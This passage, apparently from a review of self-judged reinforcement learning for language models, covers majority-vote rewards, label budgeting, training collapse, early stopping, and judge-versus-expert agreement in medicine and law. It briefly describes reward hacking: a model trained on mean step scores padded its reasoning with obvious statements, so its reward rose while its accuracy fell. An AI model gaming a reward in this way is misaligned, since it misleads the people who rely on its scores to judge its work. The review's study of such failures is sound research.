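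Agreement rose by an average of 142% across 29 tasks, but this is a relative increase, inflated by a few very low starting scores. On LLMBar, where the judge picks the better of two answers, the method made no difference for any of the three models, because a lookup table can correct little when there are only two possible labels. The method also can't separate two candidates that received the same score, so it is more useful for filtering answers or reporting their quality than for ranking candidates in GRPO or DPO.

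### Anchoring training to verified reasoning

Labels can also be used in training as an anchor, a small set of verified data that keeps the model from learning only from its own judgments. Ma and colleagues' HyTuning combines an anchor with self-certainty, the confidence reward that Intuitor uses. The model learns to imitate a few verified reasoning chains and is rewarded for its certainty on a much larger set of unlabelled questions.

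On questions with a verified chain, the method has to decide how far to trust the model's certainty. For this it uses Progressive Reasoning Gain (PRG), which measures whether each step of a chain makes the final answer more probable:

PRG = (1/T) Σ max(0, ln pₜ − ln pₜ₋₁)

T is the number of steps, and pₜ is the probability that the model gives its own final answer after the question and the first t steps. The table shows three chains of three steps each.

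| | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | PRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds towards the answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Certain from the start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Swings back and forth | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.07 |

In the first chain, the probability doubles, falls, then quadruples. The formula counts the fall as zero, which gives (0.69 + 0 + 1.39) / 3 = 0.69.

A value near zero means that the written steps did little to support the answer. The model may have guessed first and added the reasoning afterwards, or it may have known an easy answer at once. A high value is less informative. For example, the third chain scores highest because the formula ignores its reversal but counts the recovery as new progress. Like GEM's score, PRG ignores whether the answer is correct.

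Four experts rated 100 chains from a cybersecurity test without seeing their PRG. They scored how well each conclusion followed from the reasoning, from 0 to 2. Among the 20 chains with the lowest PRG, 30% received a zero from at least one expert, compared with about 6% of the other 80. The average rating was 1.51 in the lowest group and between 1.75 and 1.88 in the other four groups. Low PRG is therefore a warning sign, but discarding every chain with low PRG would also remove many sound ones.

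HyTuning turns PRG into a weight:

w = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.8 × PRG))

Training multiplies the self-certainty objective by w and the imitation objective by 1 − w. For the three chains in the table, w is 0.21, 0.003 and 0.29. Since w never exceeds 0.5, imitation gets at least half the weight. On unlabelled questions there is usually nothing to imitate, so self-certainty applies at full strength. The anchor can restrain training there only indirectly, through the parameters that all the questions share.

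In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B trained on 100 verified chains and 3,000 questions that another Qwen model had written. The fully supervised version trained on 3,112 verified chains. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three cybersecurity tests and MMLU, the general exam.

| | Limited supervision | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Imitating verified chains | 47.8 | 55.7 |
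| GRPO with answer labels | 49.2 | 57.0 |
| Intuitor | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| HyTuning | 54.1 | 56.7 |

With limited supervision, HyTuning beat Intuitor by 4.7 points. With full supervision it had no advantage over GRPO, so a developer who already has several thousand answer labels has little reason to use it.

The limited comparison is also uneven, because only HyTuning used both the 100 chains and the 3,000 questions. Ma and colleagues partly correct for this with other tests. Combining imitation and self-certainty with equal weights gave 48.9%, and training on self-certainty first and the chains second gave 49.8%, so having both kinds of data was not enough to produce the gain. But unlike equal weighting, HyTuning adjusts the weight for each chain and also favours imitation overall. The published tests do not include a fixed weight that favours imitation, such as 80%, which would show whether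 PRG is needed.

In finance, where the answers were free-form rather than multiple choice, HyTuning averaged 42.7% on two tests, compared with 34.4% for Intuitor and 17.3% for imitating 100 verified chains. The chains seem to have helped HyTuning mainly by steering the self-certainty reward, since imitating them alone barely improved on the starting model's 14.4%.

HyTuning is meant to make confident answers more reliable, but the evidence for this is thin. Ma and colleagues ranked HyTuning's and Intuitor's answers to 500 cybersecurity questions by a confidence measure that neither method had trained on. Among the 25 most confident answers from each, HyTuning had four wrong and Intuitor seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

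Language models, not experts, wrote the verified chains. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 wrote them for cybersecurity, and GPT-4o for finance. In the cybersecurity set, "verified" means that the final answer was correct. HyTuning therefore uses answer labels and teacher models, but no preference labels. In a field without a reliable teacher, experts would have to write or correct the chains, though choosing the chains carefully may save some of that work. When GPT-5 selected 100 high-quality chains using criteria from three cybersecurity experts, the model trained on them matched the results from 1,000 random chains on two of the three cybersecurity tests.

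*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024), short for "alignment with minimal annotation", is an earlier method that used its labels to train the starting model and the judge. Starting from the pretrained Llama 3 8B, it used 5,000 example answers to teach the model to follow instructions and 4,000 human scores to teach a copy of it to rate answers from 0 to 10. It then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that gave a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 9 and 0.4 to a rating of 8 produced a score of 8.6. This averaging reduced ties and raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench by 17 points.

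In each later round, the models wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts and the judge picked the best. Training then restarted from the pretrained model, using the original 5,000 examples and the selected answers from every round so far. Restarting meant that a new version didn't inherit errors from the previous version's parameters, although it could still learn them from the selected answers. After ten rounds, the model averaged 8.22 on chat benchmarks scored by GPT-4o, compared with 8.25 for Meta's instruction-tuned version, whose developers had used millions of human annotations.

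ALMA replaces much of the labelling with computation, sampling ten million answers a round, but it still needs 9,000 labelled examples. It was tested on general chat, which the pretraining data covers extensively, so the result is weaker evidence for a specialized field where the model's knowledge is patchy.

### Choosing which questions to label

If the majority answer to a question is already correct, an answer label does not change the rewards. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for questions where a label would make the largest difference. They first confirmed that wrong majority answers were the main cause of collapse in their experiments. When they used the true answers to remove only the questions whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable.

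They measure the value of a label by the corrective advantage gap:

gap = √( Σ (true advantage − pseudo-label advantage)² )

The sum runs over all the candidates for a question. Suppose five of eight chains answer the paracetamol question with 27 mg, two with the correct 270 mg and one with 1.2 mg. The majority vote gives the five 27 mg chains an advantage of +0.77 and the other three −1.29. An answer label would give the two correct chains +1.73 and the other six −0.58. The gap between the two sets of advantages is 5.28, close to the maximum of 5.66 for eight chains.

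If no chain were correct, the label would set every advantage to zero and the gap would be 2.83. Such a label prevents harm but gives the model nothing to learn from. The most valuable labels are those for questions the model can sometimes answer correctly but usually gets wrong. In the simplest case, where each chain affects the model's parameters equally and independently, the researchers show that

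alignment = 1 − gap² / (2 × number of chains)

An alignment of 1 means that training on the pseudo-label changes the model in the same direction as training on the true label, and −1 means the opposite direction. For the 5.28 gap, the alignment is −0.75, so training on the pseudo-label would undo much of what the model learns from the true label.

The developer can't calculate the gap before buying the label. The researchers' method, called CARE, therefore trains two small networks to predict it.

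1. The first network estimates whether the majority answer is right. It uses the distribution of answers, the lengths of the chains and the model's internal activations.
2. Questions with the most reliable majority answers keep their pseudo-labels. This was the top 25% for the larger Qwen models and the top 10% for the smallest.
3. For the remaining questions, the second network predicts how many chains outside the majority are correct, which determines the expected gap.
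4. The program requests labels for the questions with the largest expected gaps and discards the rest.
5. The new labels help to train both networks as well as the policy.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on six sets of maths problems for three sizes of Qwen3. The three methods in the middle could request labels for 20% of the questions.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels (TTRL) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
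| Random questions | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling random questions barely helped, because the other 80% still had pseudo-labels, many of them wrong. CARE beat a method that used the true answers to find the largest gaps. That method kept every remaining pseudo-label, while CARE discarded the doubtful ones, so discarding questions may matter as much as choosing which ones to label. Random selection and the other simple strategies also all did better when the model trained only on the labelled questions.

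The 1.7B model's accuracy was 23.2% when trained without labels and 25.7% when trained with labels for 20% of the questions. With labels for 40%, it was as accurate as with all the labels, and with 80% it was slightly more accurate. The gains were larger on a set of logic puzzles, where the same model reached 3.6% with no labels, 21.0% with CARE and 20.9% with all labels.

These budgets are large by the standards of medicine or law. The maths set had 17,398 questions, so 20% is about 3,480 labels in each of two passes over the data. A few hundred labels would give the two networks little to learn from, and Wang and colleagues did not test budgets that small. They also aimed for the best accuracy of any saved version of the model, and a developer needs more labels to identify that version.

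Yang and colleagues report a result with a smaller budget from DE-Venus, which uses a few labelled samples to decide which questions need annotation. In a business task with a fixed budget of 500 labels, methods that judged the reliability of the pseudo-labels improved the main measure by 14 points in the best case.

A developer can't also use labels chosen this way to measure the model's accuracy. They come from questions the model is likely to get wrong, so the score would be too low. A test set has to be a random sample of the questions the model will face.

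### Deciding whether to train and when to stop

To find out which starting model will benefit most from a long run, He and colleagues suggest first comparing the models' Model Collapse Steps in a short trial. Each model trains on its own majority votes until fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Models that take more steps to reach that point should have more correct answers for training to build on.

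The researchers ran the trial on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary GRPO with true answers. The trial predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, which compares the accuracy of a single chain with the chance that at least one of 256 chains is correct. The researchers chose settings that bring on collapse quickly, so full training needed 5.6 times as many tokens as the trials.

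The evidence is limited to mathematics, and the models fall into two groups. With the fastest settings, three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between these groups, so the trial is probably better at ruling out a poor starting model than at ranking several good ones. The trial predicts gains from training with true answers, but a model that benefits from those may still do badly when trained on its own judgements.

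The developer needs true answers to detect the collapse, although He and colleagues list the trial as needing none. With 32 questions per step, checking every reward would take between 448 and 6,240 answer labels for each model. Testing the model every few steps on a fixed set of perhaps 50 labelled questions would take fewer labels. This would not measure a 1% threshold accurately, but a fall from 60% to almost zero would be obvious.

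The trial doesn't show when to stop the real run, which would use gentler settings and collapse later. To decide when to stop, the developer needs a held-out set of expert-labelled questions that never enter training. In a procedure known as early stopping, the developer saves the model at regular intervals, tests each version on the held-out set and keeps the best one. Keeping earlier versions matters because, as Jin and colleagues found, later training with reliable rewards may not repair the damage.

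A small held-out set can detect only large changes. With 150 questions and 75% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a developer who stops at the first small drop will often be reacting to chance. It is more sensible to wait for two or three poor results in a row, and to count how many questions went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Eight changes for the worse and six for the better don't show a clear decline, but if twenty changed for the worse and two for the better, the developer should return to an earlier version.

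Choosing the best of many versions also inflates its score, and GEM's medical experiment had the same problem. If ten versions were equally good and their errors on 150 questions were independent, the highest score would be about 5 percentage points too high on average. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because versions tend to miss the same questions. The developer still needs a separate set of questions, used only once, for the final estimate.

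Answer labels are useful for deciding when to stop training because the same set can test every version of the model, whereas experts would have to make new comparisons for each one. For open-ended work, experts can write a rubric for each held-out question, and the developer can apply it to every version. If the model being trained also does the scoring, a change in how it judges can hide a change in its answers. Using a separate scorer, or having an expert read a small sample, avoids this.

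### An illustration with 500 labels

Suppose a developer is training a model to answer questions about medication and can afford 500 expert labels. No one has tested the following way of dividing them, and the numbers are only an illustration.

| Use | Labels | What the experts provide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the judge | 150 | Preference labels on pairs of the model's own answers |
| Anchoring training | 100 | Checked or corrected reasoning chains |
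| Correcting likely errors | 50 | Answer labels where the majority looks doubtful |
| Deciding when to stop | 100 | Answer labels on random questions |
| Final test | 100 | Answer labels on other random questions |

The 150 comparisons come first because they can change the rest of the plan. If the judge agrees with the experts on 78% of pairs, the margin of error is just under 7 points and training can go ahead. If it agrees on 55%, the margin of error is 8 points, so the judge may be no better than chance. The developer should then abandon self-judging and use most of the other 350 labels for ordinary training.

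Fifty labels are too few to train networks like those in CARE, but the developer can identify doubtful questions by simpler signs, such as a vote that splits between two answers. The developer should drop any that remain unlabelled, since in the maths experiments keeping bad pseudo-labels cancelled most of the benefit of labelling.

Some labels take longer to collect than others. Physicians in the study by Geng and colleagues needed half an hour for each detailed assessment, and at that rate 100 reasoning chains would take 50 hours. A developer without that much expert time could instead collect final answers for those questions and use them as rewards in GRPO. In the cybersecurity experiment, GRPO with 100 answer labels raised average accuracy from 39.8% to 49.2%, about as much as Intuitor achieved with 3,000 unlabelled questions. Such a run is also a useful baseline for the final test,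 because comparing against it shows whether self-judging adds anything to what the same labels can do alone.

The plan would need to change for letters to tenants, which have no single correct answer. The developer would have to use the 100 early-stopping labels to compare the current version with the starting model. Four checks would allow 25 comparisons each, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The developer would notice a collapse but could miss a slow decline until the final test.

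## Results in medicine

Medical exams are a convenient test of self-judging because researchers can hide the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to measure accuracy. Patients' questions rarely have a single correct answer, so most published gains in medicine are on exam questions. The largest came from methods that also used a teacher model, an outside scorer or medical reference material, as well as the model's own judgement.

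### Majority voting on medical exams

TTRL's majority-vote rewards produced large gains in mathematics. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to four medical tests with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an already aligned model. Two are versions of MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions. MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams, and DDXPlus involves diagnosing simulated patients. The model trained on each test's questions without their answers.

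The table gives the average accuracy of 16 chains per question, in percent. PROSE is the remedy that the same researchers propose.

| | Starting model | TTRL | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 63.6 | 67.2 | 72.4 |
| MedQA, four options | 65.4 | 67.6 | 75.6 |
| MedMCQA | 55.6 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| DDXPlus | 69.5 | 76.1 | 85.8 |
| Average | 63.5 | 67.1 | 74.0 |

TTRL added only 3.6 points on average. The answers became much less varied, and a majority vote over 16 chains was no more accurate than before training. Accuracy did not fall, so the figures look more like ordinary sharpening than the collapse Fan and colleagues describe. On three of the four tests, the trained model's average chain came within 1.2 points of its majority vote, so further training on the vote could improve it very little.

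### Why four options can be worse than free answers

To test whether medical questions are simply harder than maths problems, Fan and colleagues trained a model on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, in two forms. The model wrote its own answer in one and chose from four options in the other. The problems, model and training procedure were otherwise the same. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

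Their explanation is that wrong answers differ from one another when the model can write anything, but coincide when it has only a few options. Suppose a model writes 16 chains of reasoning for a question, and a wrong answer wins the vote in both the open-ended and multiple-choice forms.

| | Free-form | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chains | 2 | 5 |
| Chains with the most common wrong answer | 3 | 9 |
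| Other wrong chains | 11, all different | 1 on each other option |
| Chains that receive the right reward | 11 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Advantage of each correct chain | −0.48 | −1.13 |

In the free-form case, TTRL rewards three wrong chains and gives the two correct ones 0. The 11 scattered errors also get 0, as they should. With four options, TTRL rewards nine wrong chains and gives the five correct ones 0, so only the two stray errors get the right reward. The model produced more correct chains in this second case, yet the combined push against them is about six times as strong (5 × 1.13 against 2 × 0.48).

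Fan and colleagues measured this effect by subtracting the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from the accuracy of the rewards. Scattering made the rewards correct 24.6 percentage points more often than the pseudo-labels with free-form answers, but only 0.1 points more often with four options.

Collisions may not fully explain the collapse. If each question had settled on its first majority answer, average accuracy should have ended near the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than that of a single chain. A collapse requires an additional cause, possibly the shared leaning in Ding's theory, in this case towards one letter. Counting how often the model chose each letter would help to separate the two explanations, but Fan and colleagues do not report this. They also do not describe how they chose the wrong options, which matters because options based on common mistakes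 would attract more wrong chains than implausible ones.

The control is also relevant to He and colleagues' finding that training was stable on 32 or 128 maths questions but not on 512. Fan and colleagues do not state how many AMC problems they used, but if they used the 83-problem set common in this research, the four-option run collapsed at a size that He and colleagues' finding suggests is safe. The safety of small sets would then depend on the answer format as well as the number of questions. Both results could still be true, because He and colleagues measured accuracy on other questions, while Fan and colleagues measured it on the training questions. Either way, developers have no good evidence that a small set of multiple-choice questions is safe to train on.

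### Scoring the steps with an outside model

PROSE keeps TTRL's training loop but replaces the vote with scores for the reasoning.

1. The policy writes 32 chains for a question.
2. Med-PRM, a medical process reward model, gives each step a probability of being correct.
3. The lowest step score becomes the reward for the whole chain. A chain without a readable final answer gets 0.
4. GRPO updates the policy on these rewards.

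Med-PRM is a separate model with 8 billion parameters that scores reasoning steps. Its developers had a language model judge steps against retrieved clinical guidelines and medical literature, then trained Med-PRM on the verdicts. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for such scorers, takes each step's score from the model's probabilities for "+" and "−", much as Xie and colleagues did with "yes" and "no".

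PROSE uses no answer or preference labels during its own training, and Fan and colleagues describe it as label-free, but it starts from a model that was already aligned. Because an outside scorer, Med-PRM, judges the reasoning, PROSE's 74.0% is not evidence that a model can judge its own medical reasoning.

Scoring each chain of reasoning by its weakest step was essential, because a model can raise the mean score by adding obvious statements. Suppose a chain about a headache has three steps: the patient takes warfarin (0.95), ibuprofen relieves headaches (0.90), and the two are safe together (0.30). The mean is 0.72. Adding five obvious statements that each score 0.98 raises it to 0.88, although the dangerous step is still there and the lowest score is still 0.30. When Fan and colleagues trained on mean scores, the reward climbed towards 1.0, but accuracy on five-option MedQA ended 0.9 points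 below that of the untrained model. When they used the lowest score, the reward levelled off at about 0.75 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

Much of the improvement over majority voting came from the knowledge in Med-PRM, regardless of how training used it. Majority voting reached 67.2% accuracy on five-option MedQA. Using Med-PRM only to choose the pseudo-label raised this to 70.9%, and using its step scores directly as rewards raised it to 72.4%.

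Fan and colleagues also tested the model trained on five-option MedQA on other datasets. It scored 72.8% on four-option MedQA, a gain of more than 7 points, but that set contains the same exam questions with one wrong option removed. It scored 56.1% on MedMCQA and 72.3% on DDXPlus, only 0.5 and 2.8 points above the starting scores in the table. Most of the benefit was therefore limited to the questions used in training, which also makes it hard to compare PROSE with other models. PROSE scored 74.0%, well above the 66.5% of the best medical model of similar size, but that model was not trained on the test questions.

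A smaller policy gained less. With Qwen3-1.7B, PROSE averaged 61.4% by majority vote, compared with 56.1% for TTRL, but using Med-PRM to pick the best of 16 chains from the untrained policy gave 63.3%. With Qwen3-4B, PROSE scored higher than this selection method, at 73.4% compared with 68.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that a very weak model cannot learn to produce better reasoning reliably, but will occasionally write a good chain that Med-PRM can identify.

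That reversal may be noise. All 32 published scores for picking chains with Med-PRM are whole percentages, while the scores for the trained models are given to a tenth of a point. The researchers may have rounded the Med-PRM scores or tested on samples of 100 questions. If they used samples of that size, each score would have a margin of error of about 9 points, and a 2-point difference between averages would be weak evidence of a real difference.

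### Adding retrieved evidence to the vote

*MedZERO* (2026) combines agreement among a model's own answers with evidence the model looks up. One model, the Examiner, writes medical questions with answer options. Another, the Reasoner, answers them in its own words without seeing the options. It can consult the web and a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked medical facts. A separate model then matches each answer to one of the options so that a program can count how many agree. *MedZERO* keeps a question for training only if between 30% and 80% of the matched answers agree.

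The reward for each chain is

reward = match + β × support

where match is 1 if the answer belongs to the majority and 0 otherwise, and support measures how well the retrieved evidence backs the reasoning. Suppose a majority chain has a support score of 0.2 and a dissenting chain has 0.9. The dissenting chain earns more only if β is above 1.43, so with a smaller β the evidence mainly separates chains that already agree.

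MedZERO uses no preference or answer labels and starts from models that have only been pretrained. Its outside supervision comes from a curated knowledge graph, the web and a matching model. Average accuracy over six scores rose from 12.9% to 35.6% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 34.9% to 53.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Before training, the smaller model did worse than guessing. It scored 19.8% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, and 17.6% on PubMedQA, where guessing among three answers would give about 33%. A model can only score below chance if many of its answers are unusable or systematically wrong, so learning to give a clear answer probably accounts for some of the gain. Even after training, the model scored 33.5% on PubMedQA, about the same as guessing.

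Access to the tools also explains part of the improvement. MedBrowseComp is a set of 50 questions that require browsing. On the other five scores, the smaller model averaged 15.5% without tools, 22.2% with them and 33.5% after training. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MedBrowseComp rose from 4% to 46%, and this test accounts for much of MedZERO's lead over the next-best method, Agent0. The lead is 9.9 points with MedBrowseComp included and 2.8 points without it.

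MedZERO also allows a rough check on the collision problem, because it turns free answers into votes among a few options. Training with four, six or ten options per question gave nearly the same average accuracy, between 36.9% and 37.4%, even though more options should have scattered the errors more. But each version trained on a different set of questions, 601 for the four-option version and 283 for the ten-option version, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of options.

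Weak baselines are a wider problem in this literature. *RPRO* (Hsu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 27.9% on MedQA, beating medical models many times its size, but those models scored between 18% and 24%, which is close to guessing. In tests by Fan and colleagues, general models of 8 to 9 billion parameters scored between 47.5% and 63.6% on the five-option version. RPRO ranks five reasoning chains per question by coverage, accuracy and redundancy. It uses answer labels as well as a language-model judge, because its prompts give the model the final answer before it writes the chains.

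### Learning from case reports and teachers

A published case report describes a real patient's symptoms, tests, treatment and outcome, so a model can use it to write questions that the report answers. *CasePlay* (2026) does this with 4,281 reports.

1. The program picks one of up to four clinical points that the model has extracted from a report.
2. One copy of the model, the proposer, reads the report and writes a multiple-choice question about that point, with the answer.
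3. A second copy, the reasoner, answers without seeing the report. It earns 1 for matching the proposer's answer and 0 otherwise.
4. The proposer earns most for questions that the reasoner gets right half the time. It also earns more if the reasoner judges that a question draws on several clues, needs several steps and has plausible wrong options.

In one report, a patient's bowel symptoms improve on the steroid budesonide and return when the dose is reduced. The proposer generates a question about what explains this pattern, with steroid dependence as the answer. The answer is a pseudo-label because the model supplies it, but it is based on a clinician's observations. If the proposer misreads the report, training will reinforce the error.

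The reports seem to help. CasePlay and R-Zero, a similar method without documents, both began self-play at an average of 63.1% across seven benchmarks. CasePlay rose to 66.2%, while R-Zero fell slightly to 62.4%. CasePlay's largest gain, from 66.0% to 72.3%, was on LiveClin, a test based on patient narratives like those CasePlay trained on.

Most of the total improvement came before self-play, though, when the researchers trained the pretrained Qwen3-8B on 3,384 questions and 6,768 correct answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. In *MedCritical*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) also used a larger model as a teacher. They gave QwQ-32B the correct answers to 3,000 Chinese medical exam questions, had it write the reasoning, and trained Qwen2.5-7B Instruct to imitate that reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over seven benchmarks for CasePlay and on 10,887 test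 questions for MedCritical.

| | Starting model | After imitating the teacher | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CasePlay | 41.0 | 63.1 | 66.2 |
| MedCritical | 52.8 | 69.9 | 71.3 |

Teacher data account for 22.1 of the 25.2 points that CasePlay gained and 17.1 of the 18.5 that MedCritical gained. On all 13,887 questions, including those used in training, MedCritical's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 69.1% and then to 70.6%.

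In the final stage of MedCritical, which Su and colleagues call self-improvement, the student writes several answers to each question, and QwQ-32B, not the student, marks each one right or wrong. DPO then trains the student on pairs of right and wrong answers. MedCritical uses answer labels, a teacher, an outside scorer and an already aligned starting model. The scorer is fallible, since QwQ-32B answered only 67.5% of the test questions correctly.

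Su and colleagues report that pairing the student's own answers works better than using the teacher's corrections as the preferred answers, but this holds only when the score includes the training questions. On the test questions alone, two versions with the teacher's corrections scored 70.5% and 70.6%, and the version with the student's own answers scored 70.4%.

CasePlay comes closer to self-judging because the reasoner rates the questions. Removing these ratings from training lowered average accuracy from 66.2% to 64.3%. The ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with DeepSeek-V3.2's, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had also written the model's first training examples, which may partly explain the agreement. CasePlay uses no preference labels or human answer labels, but it depends on a teacher and on the clinicians who wrote the reports.

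### Rewarding the form of an explanation

Exam scores reveal little about how well a model explains something to a patient. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, worked on explanations directly. They trained Mistral-7B Instruct with PPO on 2,000 medical prompts, using the reward

reward = min(n/50, 1) + u/n + 0.3

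where n is the number of words and u is the number of different words. An answer gets the 0.3 only if it contains a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or comma, and an answer of fewer than five words loses 0.3.

The reward is a fixed formula based on surface features of the text, so the model does no judging, despite the title. For example, an answer that warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin and one that recommends it both score 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9 if each has 40 words, 32 different words and a full stop.

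On 100 new prompts, the average answer grew from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences, and the share of distinct words rose from 0.42 to 0.55. The formula rewards quantities close to these, so the changes are evidence that training worked as designed, but not that the explanations improved. On five sample questions, the trained model added useful material, such as a checklist of stroke symptoms and advice on when chest pain is an emergency. But Mishra and colleagues did not have clinicians rate the answers or test accuracy on an exam. They acknowledge both gaps and make no claim about safety.

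The published rewards also do not match the paper's formula. An answer with the starting model's average length and variety would score about 1.4, but the training curve begins between 0.01 and 0.5 and later settles around 0.5. The code may have used a different one.

The method itself needs no preference or answer labels. All of the trained model's medical knowledge, and any caution it has, comes from the aligned model used as the starting point.

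### How well model judges agree with clinicians

Rewarding a model for the content of its explanations requires a judge that can tell good explanations from bad ones roughly as a clinician would. Liu, Long and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026), using 200 fertility cases from a Chinese hospital. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each patient's record and the doctors' treatment plan, and had it write the reasoning that connects them. They used prompts with no worked examples, with five random examples, and with six that physicians had carefully chosen and written to cover different treatments.

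Two senior clinicians rated every chain from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced it. GPT-4o rated the same chains by the same criteria.

| | No examples | Five random | Six chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: clarity | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.56 |
| Clinicians: use of key information | 4.30 | 4.42 | 4.66 |
| Clinicians: clinical accuracy | 3.85 | 3.91 | 4.18 |
| GPT-4o: clinical accuracy | 3.96 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

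The clinicians clearly preferred the chains written with the chosen examples, while GPT-4o gave nearly every chain a 4 on all three criteria. In one case, both partners carried a harmful gene variant, so their embryos needed genetic testing. Two of the chains recommended conventional fertilization because the man's sperm was normal, even though this testing requires injecting a single sperm into each egg to keep stray DNA out of the sample.

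A judge that gives every candidate a 4 is useless for training. Asking the judge to compare candidates instead of scoring them might have revealed more differences, but Liu and colleagues did not try this. Their result also suggests that a small amount of expert time can be useful, since six good examples improved 200 chains. No one has yet trained a model on the improved chains.

Other studies find much better agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 comparisons between model judges and experts, in which agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement was higher on narrow tasks, such as checking individual facts in hospital summaries (89%), than on broad ones, such as mental-health counselling (73%). *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.4% agreement between GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators on 3,864 specific checklist items, which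 leave the judge less to decide.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are acceptable, because a judge that approves every answer will usually agree with the doctor but catch no omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a medical model agreed with people on 89% of judgements about missing content. A developer cannot tell whether 89% is good without knowing how many answers had something missing.

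Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and medical experts reached a kappa of 0.65 when grading open-ended exam answers against a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians averaged 0.61 with one another, and the strongest model judges came close. On exam-style questions, a good judge may agree with a doctor about as well as another doctor would. The German researchers still recommend that physicians check the results, because the judges showed bias and rarely declined to give a verdict.

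Model judges agree with physicians less reliably on realistic cases. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight model judges with physicians on five clinical tasks, and none matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five tasks. The judges' errors also varied by task. GPT-5 gave the highest scores of three leading models on one set of difficult published cases, but on another it scored answers 15 points lower than the physicians did, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct its scores. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. It recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion.

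Model judges may be too lenient towards overconfident answers when a question leaves out important facts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four model judges decided whether 50 answers to such questions expressed enough uncertainty. All four models approved more answers than the stricter clinician did. If a judge approves both a cautious answer and an overconfident one, training on its judgments won't teach the policy to prefer the cautious one.

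Most of these results also come from large models judging other models' answers, whereas the self-judging experiments in medicine have used models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the comparison on five clinical tasks, the judgments of small open models, including the Llama 3.1 8B that Fan and colleagues trained, were generally further from the physicians' than those of the leading models. A model of that size would probably judge its own advice less well than the published agreement figures suggest.

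### From exam questions to advice for patients

PROSE, MedZERO, CasePlay and MedCritical all report their main results as accuracy on questions with a known answer. An exam question also provides the facts needed to answer it. For example, a question about which painkiller a patient should avoid might include the fact that the patient takes warfarin. A real patient may only ask whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache, without mentioning warfarin. The model should first ask about other medicines, but none of the rewards used in these papers would teach it to do that.

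The evidence closest to patient advice is weaker. GEM learned preferences about answers from an online medical service, but it is unclear how many of those preferences came from doctors. Mishra and colleagues changed the form of explanations without measuring their quality. The clinicians in the fertility study read whole chains of reasoning, but the model that wrote them had not been trained on its own judgements and already had access to the correct treatment plan.

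A direct test would have doctors compare a model's answers to patients' questions before and after self-judged training, without knowing which is which. With 200 pairs of answers, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a clear improvement or decline. At the rate Lyu and colleagues paid, the comparisons would cost about $430.

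## Results in law

A model can usefully train on its own legal writing only if it can tell a good document from a poor one. A benchmark from October 2026 measures how well current models do this.

### How well models judge legal answers

*LegalRewardBench* contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The tasks fall into five groups: recalling the law, understanding documents, analysing facts and evidence, predicting decisions such as sentences, and drafting. About 30 models wrote the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most of the answers using rubrics written by legally trained annotators. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic scores. The checking took 560 hours, about 25 minutes for each pair kept.

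The table shows how often several judges picked the better answer, in percent. Guessing would give 50%.

| | All tasks | Recalling the law | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 76.5 | 70.6 |
| LegalOne-8B | 74.7 | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
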